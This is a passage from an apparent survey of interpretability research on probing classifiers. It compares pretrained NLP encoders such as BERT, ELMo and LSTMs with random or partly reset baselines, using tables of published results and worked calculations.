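Across Immer and colleagues' 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. But the random representations were Gaussian noise drawn afresh for every item, unrelated to the word or sentence, so the best probe ignored them and predicted the majority class. An untrained encoder is a fixed function of its input, so we can learn little about it from this experiment. Immer and colleagues nevertheless attribute earlier successes with random representations to overfitting. Overfitting can't explain Zhang and Bowman's results, because their probe reached about 94% on sentences outside its training data.

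The closer comparison in their study is a fixed random vector for each word, which had higher evidence than noise. We would expect this if the probe learns each word's most common label. On two sentence tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and recognizing entailment, even the pretrained models had evidence only slightly higher than noise. The researchers suggest that averaging all the word vectors into one may be the cause.

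Zhou and Srikumar (*DIRECTPROBE*, 2021) object to any measure that relies on training a classifier, including codelength. In one of their tasks, accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs of the same classifier. They instead merge vectors with the same label into clusters, as long as a cluster's region doesn't overlap with that of another label. For part-of-speech tagging with 17 labels, BERT-base needed only 17 clusters, so flat boundaries could separate the labels perfectly in the training data. By Cover's theorem, high-dimensional random vectors may pass that test too. It would be more useful to compare trained and untrained encoders by the distances between their clusters, again after rescaling the vectors.

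### Subnetwork probes on reset BERT

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tested subnetwork probes on untrained encoders. An ordinary probe adds new layers on top of BERT. A subnetwork probe instead searches for parts of BERT that already do the task and sets the remaining weights to zero. The encoder is therefore not strictly frozen, but the search can only remove connections and doesn't change the weights it keeps.

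A mask multiplies each weight, or group of weights, by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the error on the labels, with a penalty for each weight or group that remains. The search also trains a small classification head that turns BERT's output into labels. The comparison probe has the same head with one extra hidden layer below it.

Cao and colleagues ran both probes on pretrained BERT-base, on a random contextualizer that kept BERT's embeddings, and on a fully random BERT. They scored part-of-speech tagging by accuracy, parsing by labelled attachment score (the share of words with the correct parent and relation), and named entity recognition by F1.

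| Task | Probe | Pretrained | Random contextualizer | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | Hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | Hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

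According to the paper's summary, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the hidden-layer probe on pretrained models and less accurate on random ones. It is more accurate on pretrained models for all three tasks, but less accurate in only three of the six comparisons on random networks. On part of speech, it does slightly better than the hidden-layer probe on both random versions. Still, the pretrained model's gain over random is larger with the subnetwork probe in all six comparisons. For parsing, the gain over the random contextualizer is 32.6 points with the subnetwork probe and 22.6 with the hidden-layer probe, almost entirely because the subnetwork probe scores higher on pretrained BERT.

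Cao and colleagues also measured complexity in bits, with one bit for each mask. With a single mask for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, the masking probe has only 72 bits, and it still did well on part of speech and parsing. The hidden-layer probe's performance dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the classification head, which both probes train and which contains thousands of weights. Including the head could matter a great deal in a comparison with random encoders, but the complexity curves cover only pretrained BERT.

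The method was still in use in 2025, when *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* used the same masks and penalty to find subnetworks, then set each mask to exactly 0 or 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' causal tests from the same year give a more direct reason to control complexity when comparing with random weights, because sufficiently powerful maps succeeded even on untrained models.

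Cao and colleagues also found that the remaining weights were spread evenly across BERT's layers in the random contextualizer but concentrated in particular layers in pretrained BERT. Those layers were lowest for part of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for named entities.

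## How can embeddings, positions and trained layers be credited separately?

In Cao and colleagues' results, the contributions of pretrained embeddings and trained layers differ by task. With their hidden-layer probe, the embeddings seem to add 17.3 points on part-of-speech tagging and the trained layers 3.8. On dependency parsing, the embeddings seem to add 11.3 points and the layers 22.6. These figures don't separate the effects of word identity, position and random mixing, so researchers need to test other model variants besides a fully random BERT, a random contextualizer and the pretrained model.

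### A ladder of designs

Each design in the table adds something to a simpler one. The third column shows what the difference between their scores is meant to measure, and the last column lists other changes that could affect that difference.

| Design | Compared with | What the difference should measure | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings alone | Majority class | Word identity | How well the probe memorizes words |
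| Pretrained embeddings alone | Random embeddings alone | Similarity between words | Size of the numbers, sometimes vector length |
| Position vectors alone | Majority class | Typical places of labels in a sentence | Sentence length, if the vectors are pooled |
| Fully random encoder | Random embeddings alone | Untrained mixing of words and positions | Vector length, blurring of word identity |
| Random contextualizer | Fully random encoder | Pretrained embeddings below random layers | Size of the numbers entering the layers |
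| Random contextualizer | Pretrained embeddings alone | Random context | Vector length, blurring of word identity |
| Partly reset model | Random contextualizer | The trained layers that remain | Poor fit between trained and reset layers |
| Full model | Partly reset model | The layers that were reset | Removal of that poor fit |
| Full model | Random contextualizer | All training above the embeddings | Repair of damage done by random layers |

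A researcher can start from random embeddings and then either switch to pretrained embeddings or add random layers, so the baselines can be ordered in more than one way. They don't include trained layers over random embeddings. That combination is easy to build, but the layers learned to work with particular word vectors, so a low score might only show that they can't process unfamiliar ones.

Partly reset models have a similar problem. If a researcher resets layer 5 of a frozen 12-layer model and probes layer 12, layers 6 to 12 receive inputs unlike any they had in training. The drop in accuracy then reflects both the loss of layer 5's trained weights and the disruption of the seven layers above it. Resetting only the top layers avoids this, but probing just below them would measure directly what the remaining layers provide.

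### Position without words

In BERT, a position-only probe would receive each token's position vector and no information about the word. The vector helps with tagging only if some word classes are more common in certain places in a sentence, such as pronouns at the start.

Position is much more useful for finding parse trees. Hewitt and Manning's random BiLSTM beat ELMo's layer 0 by 33.0 points, and their linear chain, a baseline that uses only position and no network, accounts for 22.1 of those points.

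A different design keeps the trained layers and gives every token the same word embedding, so that only the position vectors differ. The probe's score then measures what the layers compute from position, although the model was rarely if ever trained on such sentences. The design fails completely for models with rotary position embeddings, which many recent language models use. These models have no position vectors and instead rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on its position, which changes the attention weights. But if all tokens have the same embedding, their value vectors are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same. Every token then has the same vector at every layer, even though position affects attention in ordinary sentences.

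LSTMs have no position vectors. They encode word order by processing words one at a time, so a researcher can't remove the order information without also changing how the network combines neighbouring words.

Supplying positions doesn't guarantee that a probe can use word order. Wieting and Kiela found that positional encoding did not help their random projection encoder. Averaging loses the order unless a nonlinear step first combines each word with its position, as in the first attention layer of an untrained transformer. A score for position vectors alone can therefore understate what they contribute to a complete encoder. Running an untrained transformer with and without them would be more informative.

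### Random context's share of ELMo's gain

Voita and Titov's random ELMo keeps the trained layer 0, which makes it possible to divide the gain from context into two parts. If E is the accuracy at layer 0, R the accuracy with a random first LSTM layer and T the accuracy with the trained one, random context's share is

(R − E) / (T − E)

For part of speech, the three accuracies are 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8%, so the share is 4.4/6.5, or 68%. For constituents, they are 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so the share is 1.7/10.5, or 16%. The table adds the other five tasks. Its last column gives progress as the factor by which the error rate falls, instead of in percentage points.

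| Task | Gain from random context | Gain from trained context | Random share, by points | Random share, by error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 9.4 | 13.1 | 72% | 59% |
| Relations | 13.3 | 19.4 | 69% | 62% |
| Part of speech | 4.4 | 6.5 | 68% | 51% |
| Named entities | 1.2 | 2.7 | 44% | 39% |
| Semantic roles | 3.3 | 10.8 | 31% | 23% |
| Coreference | 0.8 | 3.0 | 27% | 23% |
| Constituents | 1.7 | 10.5 | 16% | 13% |

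The two shares differ most for part of speech, where accuracy is closest to 100%. The probe mislabels 8.7% of words at layer 0, 4.3% with random context and 2.2% with trained context. Each step roughly halves the errors, but the first raises accuracy by 4.4 points and the second by 2.1.

A ceiling below 100% makes this worse. If annotation errors kept every probe below 96%, random context would still reach 95.7%, and its share would be at least 94% however good the trained vectors were. A large share on an easy task may only mean that scores cannot rise much further, whatever training added.

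The shares are unstable when the total gain is small. On coreference, the trained layer improves on layer 0 by only 3.0 points. If the random layer had scored half a point higher, its share of that gain would have risen from 27% to 43%. On constituents, the same half point would raise the share only from 16% to 21%.

The split also depends on which trained layer is used. On dependencies, random context accounts for 72% of the gain with ELMo's first LSTM layer and 80% with its second. The share rises because the trained network's score falls from 94.0% to 92.8%, while the random network's barely changes (90.3% and 90.4%). Measuring the same models by codelength gives yet another split.

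A random share of two thirds also doesn't show that training reproduces what random context provides and adds another third. Suppose a probe on layer 0 makes 100 mistakes, of which a probe on the random layer corrects 50 and a probe on the trained layer corrects 75. The random share is two thirds even if only 30 of the corrected words are the same. A researcher would have to compare the predictions word by word to measure this overlap.

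### Why the contributions depend on the order

Every version of ELMo in this comparison has a pretrained layer 0, so the comparison can't measure how much the embeddings contribute. Wieting and Kiela also ran their random encoders on random word embeddings. The scores below are averages over their ten applied tasks, using their default method for drawing all random numbers.

| Encoder | Random embeddings | Pretrained GloVe | Gain from pretrained embeddings |
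|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled embeddings, 300 numbers | 69.6 | 79.9 | 10.3 |
| Random LSTM, 4,096 numbers | 74.6 | 81.8 | 7.2 |
| Gain from the random LSTM | 5.0 | 1.9 | – |

The strongest encoder scores 12.2 points higher than the weakest. If we add pretrained embeddings first, they account for 10.3 points of that gain and the LSTM for 1.9. If we add the LSTM first, it accounts for 5.0 and the embeddings for 7.2. Both calculations are correct. The two components partly make up for each other's absence, so how much each one adds depends on whether the other is already present.

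Wieting and Kiela's own estimate of the benefit of pretrained embeddings is 5.4 points. It is lower because, for each task, they compared the best random encoder and initialization for each kind of embedding. The benefit is 9.3 points on the Sentiment Treebank and 8.6 on movie reviews, but only 1.4 on entailment and 0.9 on paraphrase. They point out that when a task involves comparing two sentences, a word missing from the probe's training data can still help if it occurs in both. In a single review, such a word's random vector provides almost no information about sentiment. This explanation works less well for relatedness and similarity, the other two tasks with sentence pairs, where pretrained embeddings add 4.6 and 5.1 points. Those tasks require graded ratings, and knowing that two different words have similar meanings probably helps.

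When the embeddings are random, the whole gain from adding an LSTM comes from vector length. Wieting and Kiela also gave each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers and pooled these vectors with no layers above them. With the default initialization, this encoder scores 76.7 on average, compared with 74.6 for the random LSTM. Longer random vectors overlap less, so a probe can pick out individual words from the pooled vector more easily. The typical cosine between two random vectors is about 0.06 with 300 numbers and 0.02 with 4,096. If Wieting and Kiela had included this encoder when estimating the benefit of pretrained embeddings, their estimate would have fallen from 5.4 points to 3.9.

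The initialization can change the result even more. With orthogonal random weights, the random LSTM averages 81.6 on GloVe but 63.3 on random embeddings, a difference of 18.3 points instead of 7.2. With the random embeddings, it scored 63.8% on customer reviews in all five draws, which suggests that the probe gave every review the same label. A likely cause is that making a very tall embedding table orthogonal makes its entries tiny, and a probe with a standard learning rate may barely learn from them. Much of the 18.3-point difference would then reflect a failure to train the probe.

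### Conditional probing

Subtracting one score from another also fails when a layer gains some information and loses other information. A deep layer might resolve ambiguous words well but no longer identify unambiguous ones clearly. It could then score lower than the word embeddings, even though it contains information they lack.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the probe both sources at once. Let v be the baseline vector, such as a word embedding, and h the vector from the layer under study. The usual gain and the conditional gain are

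usual gain = S(h) − S(v)

conditional gain = S([v; h]) − S([v; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end. In the last term, a vector of zeros replaces h. Because both probes receive the embedding, the layer gets credit only for what it adds and isn't penalized for leaving out what the embedding already provides.

Suppose that 10% of the words in a text are ambiguous, nouns half the time and verbs the other half, and the other 90% have only one possible tag. A probe on the embeddings gets 95% right. If a layer records only the correct tag of each ambiguous word, a probe on that layer alone might get 30%, so the usual gain is −65 points. A probe on both the embeddings and the layer gets 100%, so the conditional gain is +5 points.

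Hewitt and colleagues measure the scores in bits by using the negative cross-entropy loss. The conditional gain is then an estimate of

I_V(h → y | v) = H_V(y | v) − H_V(y | v, h)

where V is the chosen family of probes and H_V is the lowest average number of bits per label that any probe in the family can reach. If V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary conditional mutual information, and a baseline that preserved the whole sentence would leave nothing for any layer to add. Hewitt and colleagues use linear probes instead, so a layer gets credit for making information linearly readable.

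They tested pretrained ELMo with layer 0 as the baseline. The table gives the gains in bits per label.

| Task | Usual gain, layer 1 | Usual gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
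| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By the usual measure, the second layer is 0.04 bits worse than the first on both part-of-speech tasks. By the conditional measure, where the probe also has layer 0, it is worse by 0.02 bits on the 17 tags and 0.01 bits on the detailed tags. The decline therefore shrinks by about half on the 17 tags and about three quarters on the detailed tags, though these shares are rough because the gains are rounded to 0.01 bits. On dependency labels, the difference between the layers shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

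Similarly, part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later of RoBERTa's twelve layers, but the portion missing from the embeddings remains readable much deeper into the network. Conditioning on the embeddings reduces the differences between layers for dependency labels but doesn't change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

For sentiment, ELMo's first layer has a conditional gain of 0.17 bits and a usual gain of 0.18. In theory the conditional gain can't be lower, because a probe with both inputs could ignore the embedding. The estimate must contain some error from training or the limited data, so differences of 0.01 bits mean little. Conditional probing also doesn't measure how many labelled examples the probe needs, though Hewitt and colleagues note that it could be combined with codelength to do so.

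These experiments did not include an untrained network, but v could come from a random contextualizer instead of a word embedding. The conditional gain would then measure what the trained layer adds to random context. Swapping the two vectors would measure what is readable from random context but obscured by training, such as the identity of neighbouring words. This second gain would be zero if everything readable from the random contextualizer were still readable from the trained layer, so the two gains together would be much more informative than a single gain over random.

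### Resetting layers and then fine-tuning

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept BERT-base's word embeddings, replaced all layers above a chosen point with random weights, and then fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples. Fine-tuning could change every weight, so the reset layers were random only at the start. The final score therefore measures how good the remaining pretrained weights are as a starting point for learning, rather than what a probe can read from the vectors as they are.

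The tasks were to classify a sentence's sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and decide whether a passage answers a question. Tamkin and colleagues used 500, 5,000 or 50,000 training examples, though the acceptability dataset had fewer than 50,000. With more data, the early layers usually provided more of the benefit, perhaps because the model could learn a substitute for the later ones during fine-tuning. With 500 examples, the results were closer to those of probes on the frozen layers.

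Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a layer's probing score doesn't generally predict how much its weights help fine-tuning. Their main evidence is that probes scored near chance on the first six layers, although keeping those layers' pretrained weights greatly improved fine-tuning. The probing scores are suspiciously low, at least for sentiment, because Wieting and Kiela got 80.0% on the same dataset from pooled GloVe vectors, and BERT's early layers should still contain plenty of information about individual words. The only standard learning rate that Tamkin and colleagues list is 0.00002, which is normal for fine-tuning BERT but very low for training a new linear probe. If they used it for the probes too, the probes may have learned too little.

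They also reset blocks of three layers. The answer-finding task depended almost entirely on the first four layers, sentiment suffered most when middle layers were reset, and the effects on acceptability were spread more evenly across layers. Resetting any one layer had little effect, except for the first layer on acceptability. Single layers may still contribute to the pretrained model, because fine-tuning can repair a reset layer and the residual connections allow the model to bypass much of it.

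### Rotated vectors and shuffled weights

Fresh random weights differ from trained ones in both their values and their arrangement, while other baselines change less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the vectors, partly trained checkpoints and shuffled labels alongside full and partial resets, and stresses that each is suited to a different question. Some of them are uninformative about a linear probe's accuracy.

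A rotation is one of these. It multiplies every vector h by the same orthonormal matrix Q. If a linear probe computed Ah + b before, a probe with the matrix AQᵀ makes identical predictions afterwards, because

(AQᵀ)(Qh) + b = Ah + b

The new matrix has the same overall size as A, so a standard penalty on large weights doesn't affect the result. In a test against 100 rotated copies, every copy would ideally tie with the original and the p-value would be (1 + 100)/101 = 1. That p-value wouldn't be evidence against pretraining, because the test couldn't have had any other outcome. Rotation doesn't affect Hewitt and Manning's structural probe either, because its matrix can absorb Q in the same way.

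Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because they spread the content of each coordinate over all the others. They could also affect Voita and Titov's variational codelength, which favours probes that ignore some input numbers entirely. Their part-of-speech probe on ELMo's layer 0 used only 406 of the 1,024 input numbers. After a rotation, it might need far more of them and a longer code to reach the same accuracy.

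The table compares several such changes, each applied to a frozen model before the researcher trains a new probe.

| Change | What it preserves | Can a linear probe's accuracy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate all vectors, or reorder their coordinates, in the same way | All distances and angles | No |
| Apply another invertible linear map to all vectors | All linearly readable information | Only through weight penalties or limited training |
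| Reorder a layer's hidden units together with their connections | The layer's exact output | No |
| Shuffle the numbers within each trained weight matrix | The distribution of the weights | Usually |
| Reassign the pretrained word vectors to different words | All distances between word vectors | Usually |
| Shuffle the labels | The vectors themselves | Yes |

Shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix tests whether the arrangement of the weights matters or only their sizes. If the shuffled model scores about as well as the pretrained one, the arrangement that training produced isn't needed for the task. The test works only if the layers do something that a linear probe can't undo. If a layer just multiplies each embedding by a square matrix, the trained and shuffled matrices will almost certainly both have inverses, so a linear probe with enough data can do equally well on either.

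Randomly shuffling the GloVe vectors among words would avoid the scale problem in Wieting and Kiela's experiment. *Cat* might get the vector of *of*, for example. The set of vectors would keep the same lengths and distances, and only the connection between each word and its vector would be lost. Any drop in accuracy must then come from losing that connection, not from very small numbers.

Shuffled labels are a much weaker baseline. They show how well a probe appears to perform when there is nothing to learn, so they can reveal overfitting or a fault in the evaluation. Both pretrained and untrained encoders should normally beat this baseline, because even random vectors preserve word identity.

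Tamkin and colleagues kept all of BERT's trained weights but put its twelve layers in a random order, then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. On average, it performed not much better than a model with random layers. The benefit of pretraining therefore can't come mainly from giving each layer weights of a suitable size. Orders that did well on one of the three tasks also tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 over ten orders. The experiment doesn't show what a probe could have read from the shuffled layers before fine-tuning.

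## Does a high random score reflect architecture, the probe's own learning or an easy dataset?

Resetting parts of a model can show which component raises a probe's score, but it doesn't explain why an untrained encoder often scores well. There are three common explanations. The architecture may process language in a useful way even with random weights, the probe may learn the task on its own from the words that random layers preserve, or the dataset may be so repetitive that almost any consistent encoding of words is enough for a high score.

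Architecture, the probe's own learning and an easy dataset can all contribute to the same prediction. When a probe on an untrained LSTM tags *back* correctly, recurrence supplies information about the preceding word, the probe has learned from labelled examples what that word implies about the tag, and the test sentence may repeat a phrase from the training text. The table lists experiments that can show which explanation matters most.

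| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful architecture | Compare untrained designs with the same embeddings, vector length and probe | One design clearly beats the others and a plain average of the embeddings |
| The probe's own learning | Cut the number of labels, or test on new words and contexts | The untrained encoder loses much more accuracy than the pretrained one |
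| Easy dataset | Apply a rule that needs no vectors, then remove the items it gets right | The rule scores almost as high as the probe, and the untrained encoder does badly on what remains |

The experiments that test for the probe's own learning overlap with those that test for an easy dataset. For example, removing test words that also occur in the training data makes the dataset harder, but it also tests the probe only on words it has never seen.

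### Does a random LSTM have a built-in bias towards language?

Conneau and colleagues favour the architecture as the explanation. Their untrained BiLSTM-max did so well that they thought it "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", where a prior is a bias built into the design before any training.

They attribute part of the result to the pretrained word embeddings and to the word order information that a random recurrent network preserves. Their evidence that something else also contributes is the disputed replaced-word task. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored at chance on that task, so the argument needs other support.

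On the seven remaining tasks that don't test surface facts, the untrained BiLSTM-max averages 73.4%, against 66.0% for averaged fastText embeddings. Almost two thirds of this lead comes from the two tasks that depend on order, detecting swapped words and swapped clauses. The BiLSTM's vector is also longer, with at least 512 numbers instead of 300. These results suggest that the architecture gives a modest advantage because a recurrent network records word order and max pooling keeps it readable.

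If a random score measured how well a design suits language, the design that scores highest untrained should still score highest after training. The table gives each design's average score over the same seven tasks, before and after training on German translation.

| Encoder | Untrained | Trained on German translation |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 73.4 | 79.1 |
| BiLSTM-last | 66.2 | 74.4 |
| Convolutional network | 60.1 | 78.7 |

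The convolutional network scored lowest with random weights but came within half a point of the top score after training, so its random score was a poor guide to what it could learn.

Conneau and colleagues also point to similar observations by Ulyanov and colleagues (2017) about untrained image networks. Ulyanov and colleagues start from a random convolutional network, fit its weights to a single damaged image, and stop before the network reproduces the damage. This shows that the convolutional design favours natural images over noise, but the parallel with probing a random encoder is loose because the weights don't stay frozen and there is no probe.

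*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites older vision experiments with frozen random filters, in which Saxe and colleagues found that training improved image networks less than changing the architecture did. The sentence encoders don't follow this pattern. Training adds 18.6 points to the convolutional network, while the best and worst untrained designs differ by only 13.3 points.

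### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas's own experiments seem to give much stronger evidence for the architecture. They froze the random layers of a small transformer and trained only its word embeddings, position embeddings and output layer. With two layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, the model reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On ten-digit addition, a fully trained LSTM got 53.0%.

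The results look different when fewer parts learn. The table gives accuracy on test items, as the median of ten random initializations.

| Task | Output layer trained | Embeddings trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Finding a marked value | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |

Training only the output layer is the closest equivalent to a probe on a fully random encoder. In modular addition, that layer can memorize part of the addition table without learning the rule. It gets 47.9% of its training pairs right but only 0.4% of new pairs, no better than guessing among 199 answers.

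When the embeddings are trained, the error signal passes back through the frozen random layers and adjusts each number's vector until those layers turn it into something the output layer can use. In modular addition, the learned vectors form circles, as they do in fully trained models. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, because training confines the input to a few directions in which the random network already performs the required computation. Ten directions account for 72.9% of the variation in these embeddings, compared with 42.0% in a fully trained model.

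Zhong and Andreas's experiment therefore shows what random layers can support once training has found suitable inputs for them. Probing baselines don't include this training. Even in a random contextualizer, the pretrained embeddings were learned without the random layers above them, so neither is adapted to the other. The abilities that Zhong and Andreas found can't explain a high probe score on such an encoder.

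Those abilities have limits. With only 16 numbers per vector, the random transformer gets 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained model of that size gets 97.2%. When the task is to memorize a third number for each arbitrary pair of numbers, a random transformer memorizes 4.5% of the associations and a fully trained one memorizes 80.5%.

On simple children's stories, the random transformer's output is largely grammatical but makes little sense. Its loss is 2.64, while fully trained models reach 1.35. A fully trained model with about 0.7 million weights does roughly as well as the random transformer, in which about 10 million weights are trained.

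### A probe that needs only the neighbouring words

*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) argues that even a probe on a pretrained encoder may be learning the task itself. Its context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. If so, the encoder supplies those words and the probe learns the grammar from its labels.

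They first used Zhang and Bowman's test to check that a probe could identify neighbouring words from a single vector. The probe had 43,124 training examples and chose among 8,282 words. From pretrained BERT, it identified the next word 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time. For words three positions away, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with about 6% from layer 0. From ELMo's first layer, accuracy was about 44% for each adjacent word.

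According to Kunz and Kuhlmann, a gain over a random contextualizer can't rule out the hypothesis, because the pretrained encoder may just record context better. This is a serious concern for BERT because an untrained transformer adds little more than an average of the sentence to each word, so it should preserve much less information about adjacent words. That difference alone could explain some of pretrained BERT's gain in tagging, though Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't run the neighbour test on an untrained BERT.

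The concern doesn't apply to LSTMs, because Zhang and Bowman's untrained ones preserved neighbouring words better than the trained ones did. One possible reply is Kunz and Kuhlmann's point that recovering a similar word would often help a probe almost as much as recovering the exact one. A trained LSTM's vectors might indicate that the previous word was a determiner without indicating which one. But then they would contain something close to a word class, which is the kind of linguistic information the probe was meant to detect. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linguistic structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that there is a continuum between vectors with no useful information and vectors that represent grammar directly, and they prefer to ask how much the features help in learning a task.

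They also found that training with few labels is a less reliable test than it appears. If pretraining makes a property easier to extract, contextual vectors should help more as labels become scarce. But when the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's layer 0 beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more. Words such as *the* have one fixed vector in layer 0, so the probe can quickly learn the relations they usually take part in.

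Vector length affected the result too. ELMo's layer 0 normally did worse than its first LSTM layer at every sample size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each layer 0 vector to a copy of itself, the doubled vectors did better than the LSTM layer until the probe had about 2,000 examples. The copy contains no new information, but the probe probably learns faster because each update changes two sets of weights. With all the data, the doubled and ordinary vectors scored almost the same (72.9% and 72.7%), and the LSTM layer scored 85.7%.

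These experiments show that a learning curve partly reflects how quickly the probe trains. They compare pretrained layers with each other, so they don't contradict Zhang and Bowman's finding that scarce labels reduce probe performance far more for an untrained LSTM than for a trained one.

### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

A probe that memorizes words should fail on tests where the correct answers differ from what it memorized. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) built such tests for pretrained BERT. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe was trained only on words that had their most frequent tag and tested on words that had a different one. A lookup table of words and their training tags would mislabel every test word that appeared in training.

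Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than in an ordinary test, depending on the layer. Some of this drop occurs because the test words are hard, since a probe trained on all the examples also lost 11 to 35 points on them. The lowest layers did worst, which suggests that the probe relied on word identity there and could use more general information in higher layers.

For dependency labelling, a probe trained on adjacent words and tested on words more than four positions apart reached at most 46% in any layer. Adding words two positions apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62%, while a probe trained on links of every length reached 85% on the same test items. Training on short sentences and testing on long ones changed tagging scores by at most three points.

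A probe can fail these tests even if the vectors encode the property. If every training word has its most frequent tag, the probe can succeed in training without using context, so it may ignore context that would help in the test. The study doesn't include an untrained encoder, which would make the tests more informative. If a probe tagged the hard words correctly with the pretrained encoder but not with the untrained one, the probe's memorization of words would be a good explanation of the untrained encoder's score in ordinary tests.

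### Seventeen datasets without their repeated items

Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute high random scores to the datasets. They examined 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks and looked for test items that a probe could label by remembering its training data. For instance, if *Google* always has the label "organization" in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test without any information about the context.

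They removed these items and compared pretrained BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialized copies. The random encoders lost a larger percentage of their accuracy than the pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as large a percentage in eight of those 11. The table shows results for BERT and a probe with one hidden layer. The accuracies on all items were calculated from the published accuracies after filtering and the percentage losses.

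| Dataset | Items removed | Pretrained, all items | Random, all items | Pretrained, remaining items | Random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Dependency links (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
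| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 45% | 79.0 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations (SemEval) | 3% | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

On parts of speech, pretrained BERT's gain over the random encoder grows from about 14 points to 35 when the filter is applied, so repetition in the dataset clearly helps the random encoder. But the filter's description is hard to reconcile with its effect. It should remove only words that have a single tag in the training data, yet it removes 97% of the test words. By Jurafsky and Martin's count, words that can take more than one tag make up 55% of running text in this corpus. The numbers make more sense if the filter removed every word that occurs in the training data.

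In that case, the test uses about 1,600 of the original 56,684 words, and nearly all of those 1,600 are new to the probe. Random embeddings don't place a new word near similar known words, so the random encoder has to do badly. The result would support the probe explanation as much as the dataset explanation, because it would show that the probe had learned its tags word by word.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets largely explain why random and pretrained encoders score alike. Their results only partly support this. On most of these datasets, the pretrained encoder's gain over the random one was already large before they filtered the data. Filtering slightly shrinks the gain on dependency links, where the probe decides whether two words are linked and the random encoder comes closest to the pretrained one. The relation data has almost no repeated items, and random BERT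 does badly with or without them.

The relation task also shows how much the choice of untrained encoder matters. Random BERT scored 26%, while Voita and Titov's ELMo with random upper layers scored 69%, most likely because of ELMo's pretrained word vectors. The best-known cases of random encoders nearly matching trained ones involve random contextualizers and Zhang and Bowman's LSTM, so analyzing random BERT can't establish what caused them.

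Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that codelength is needed for large datasets. For a simple probe with p weights and n labels, they approximate the codelength as the best-fitting probe's loss plus (p/2) log n. If a random and a pretrained encoder produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, the second term is the same for both, so only the loss can differ. But the approximation requires many labels per weight and leaves out how fast the probe learned, which the online code includes.

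### Phonemes in untrained speech encoders

A probe can't look up speech sounds as it can words, because no two recordings of a sound are identical. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained and untrained versions of three speech encoders. Two transcribe speech, one with a transformer and one with a recurrent network. The third, also recurrent, matches spoken captions to pictures.

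They looked for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, in two ways. The first was an ordinary linear probe. The second, representational similarity analysis, trains no classifier. It measures how similar each pair of vectors is, measures how similar the corresponding sounds are, and calculates the correlation between the two. For whole utterances, the similarity of two phoneme sequences a and b is

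1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer sequence)

*Cat* and *cap* differ in one of three phonemes, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

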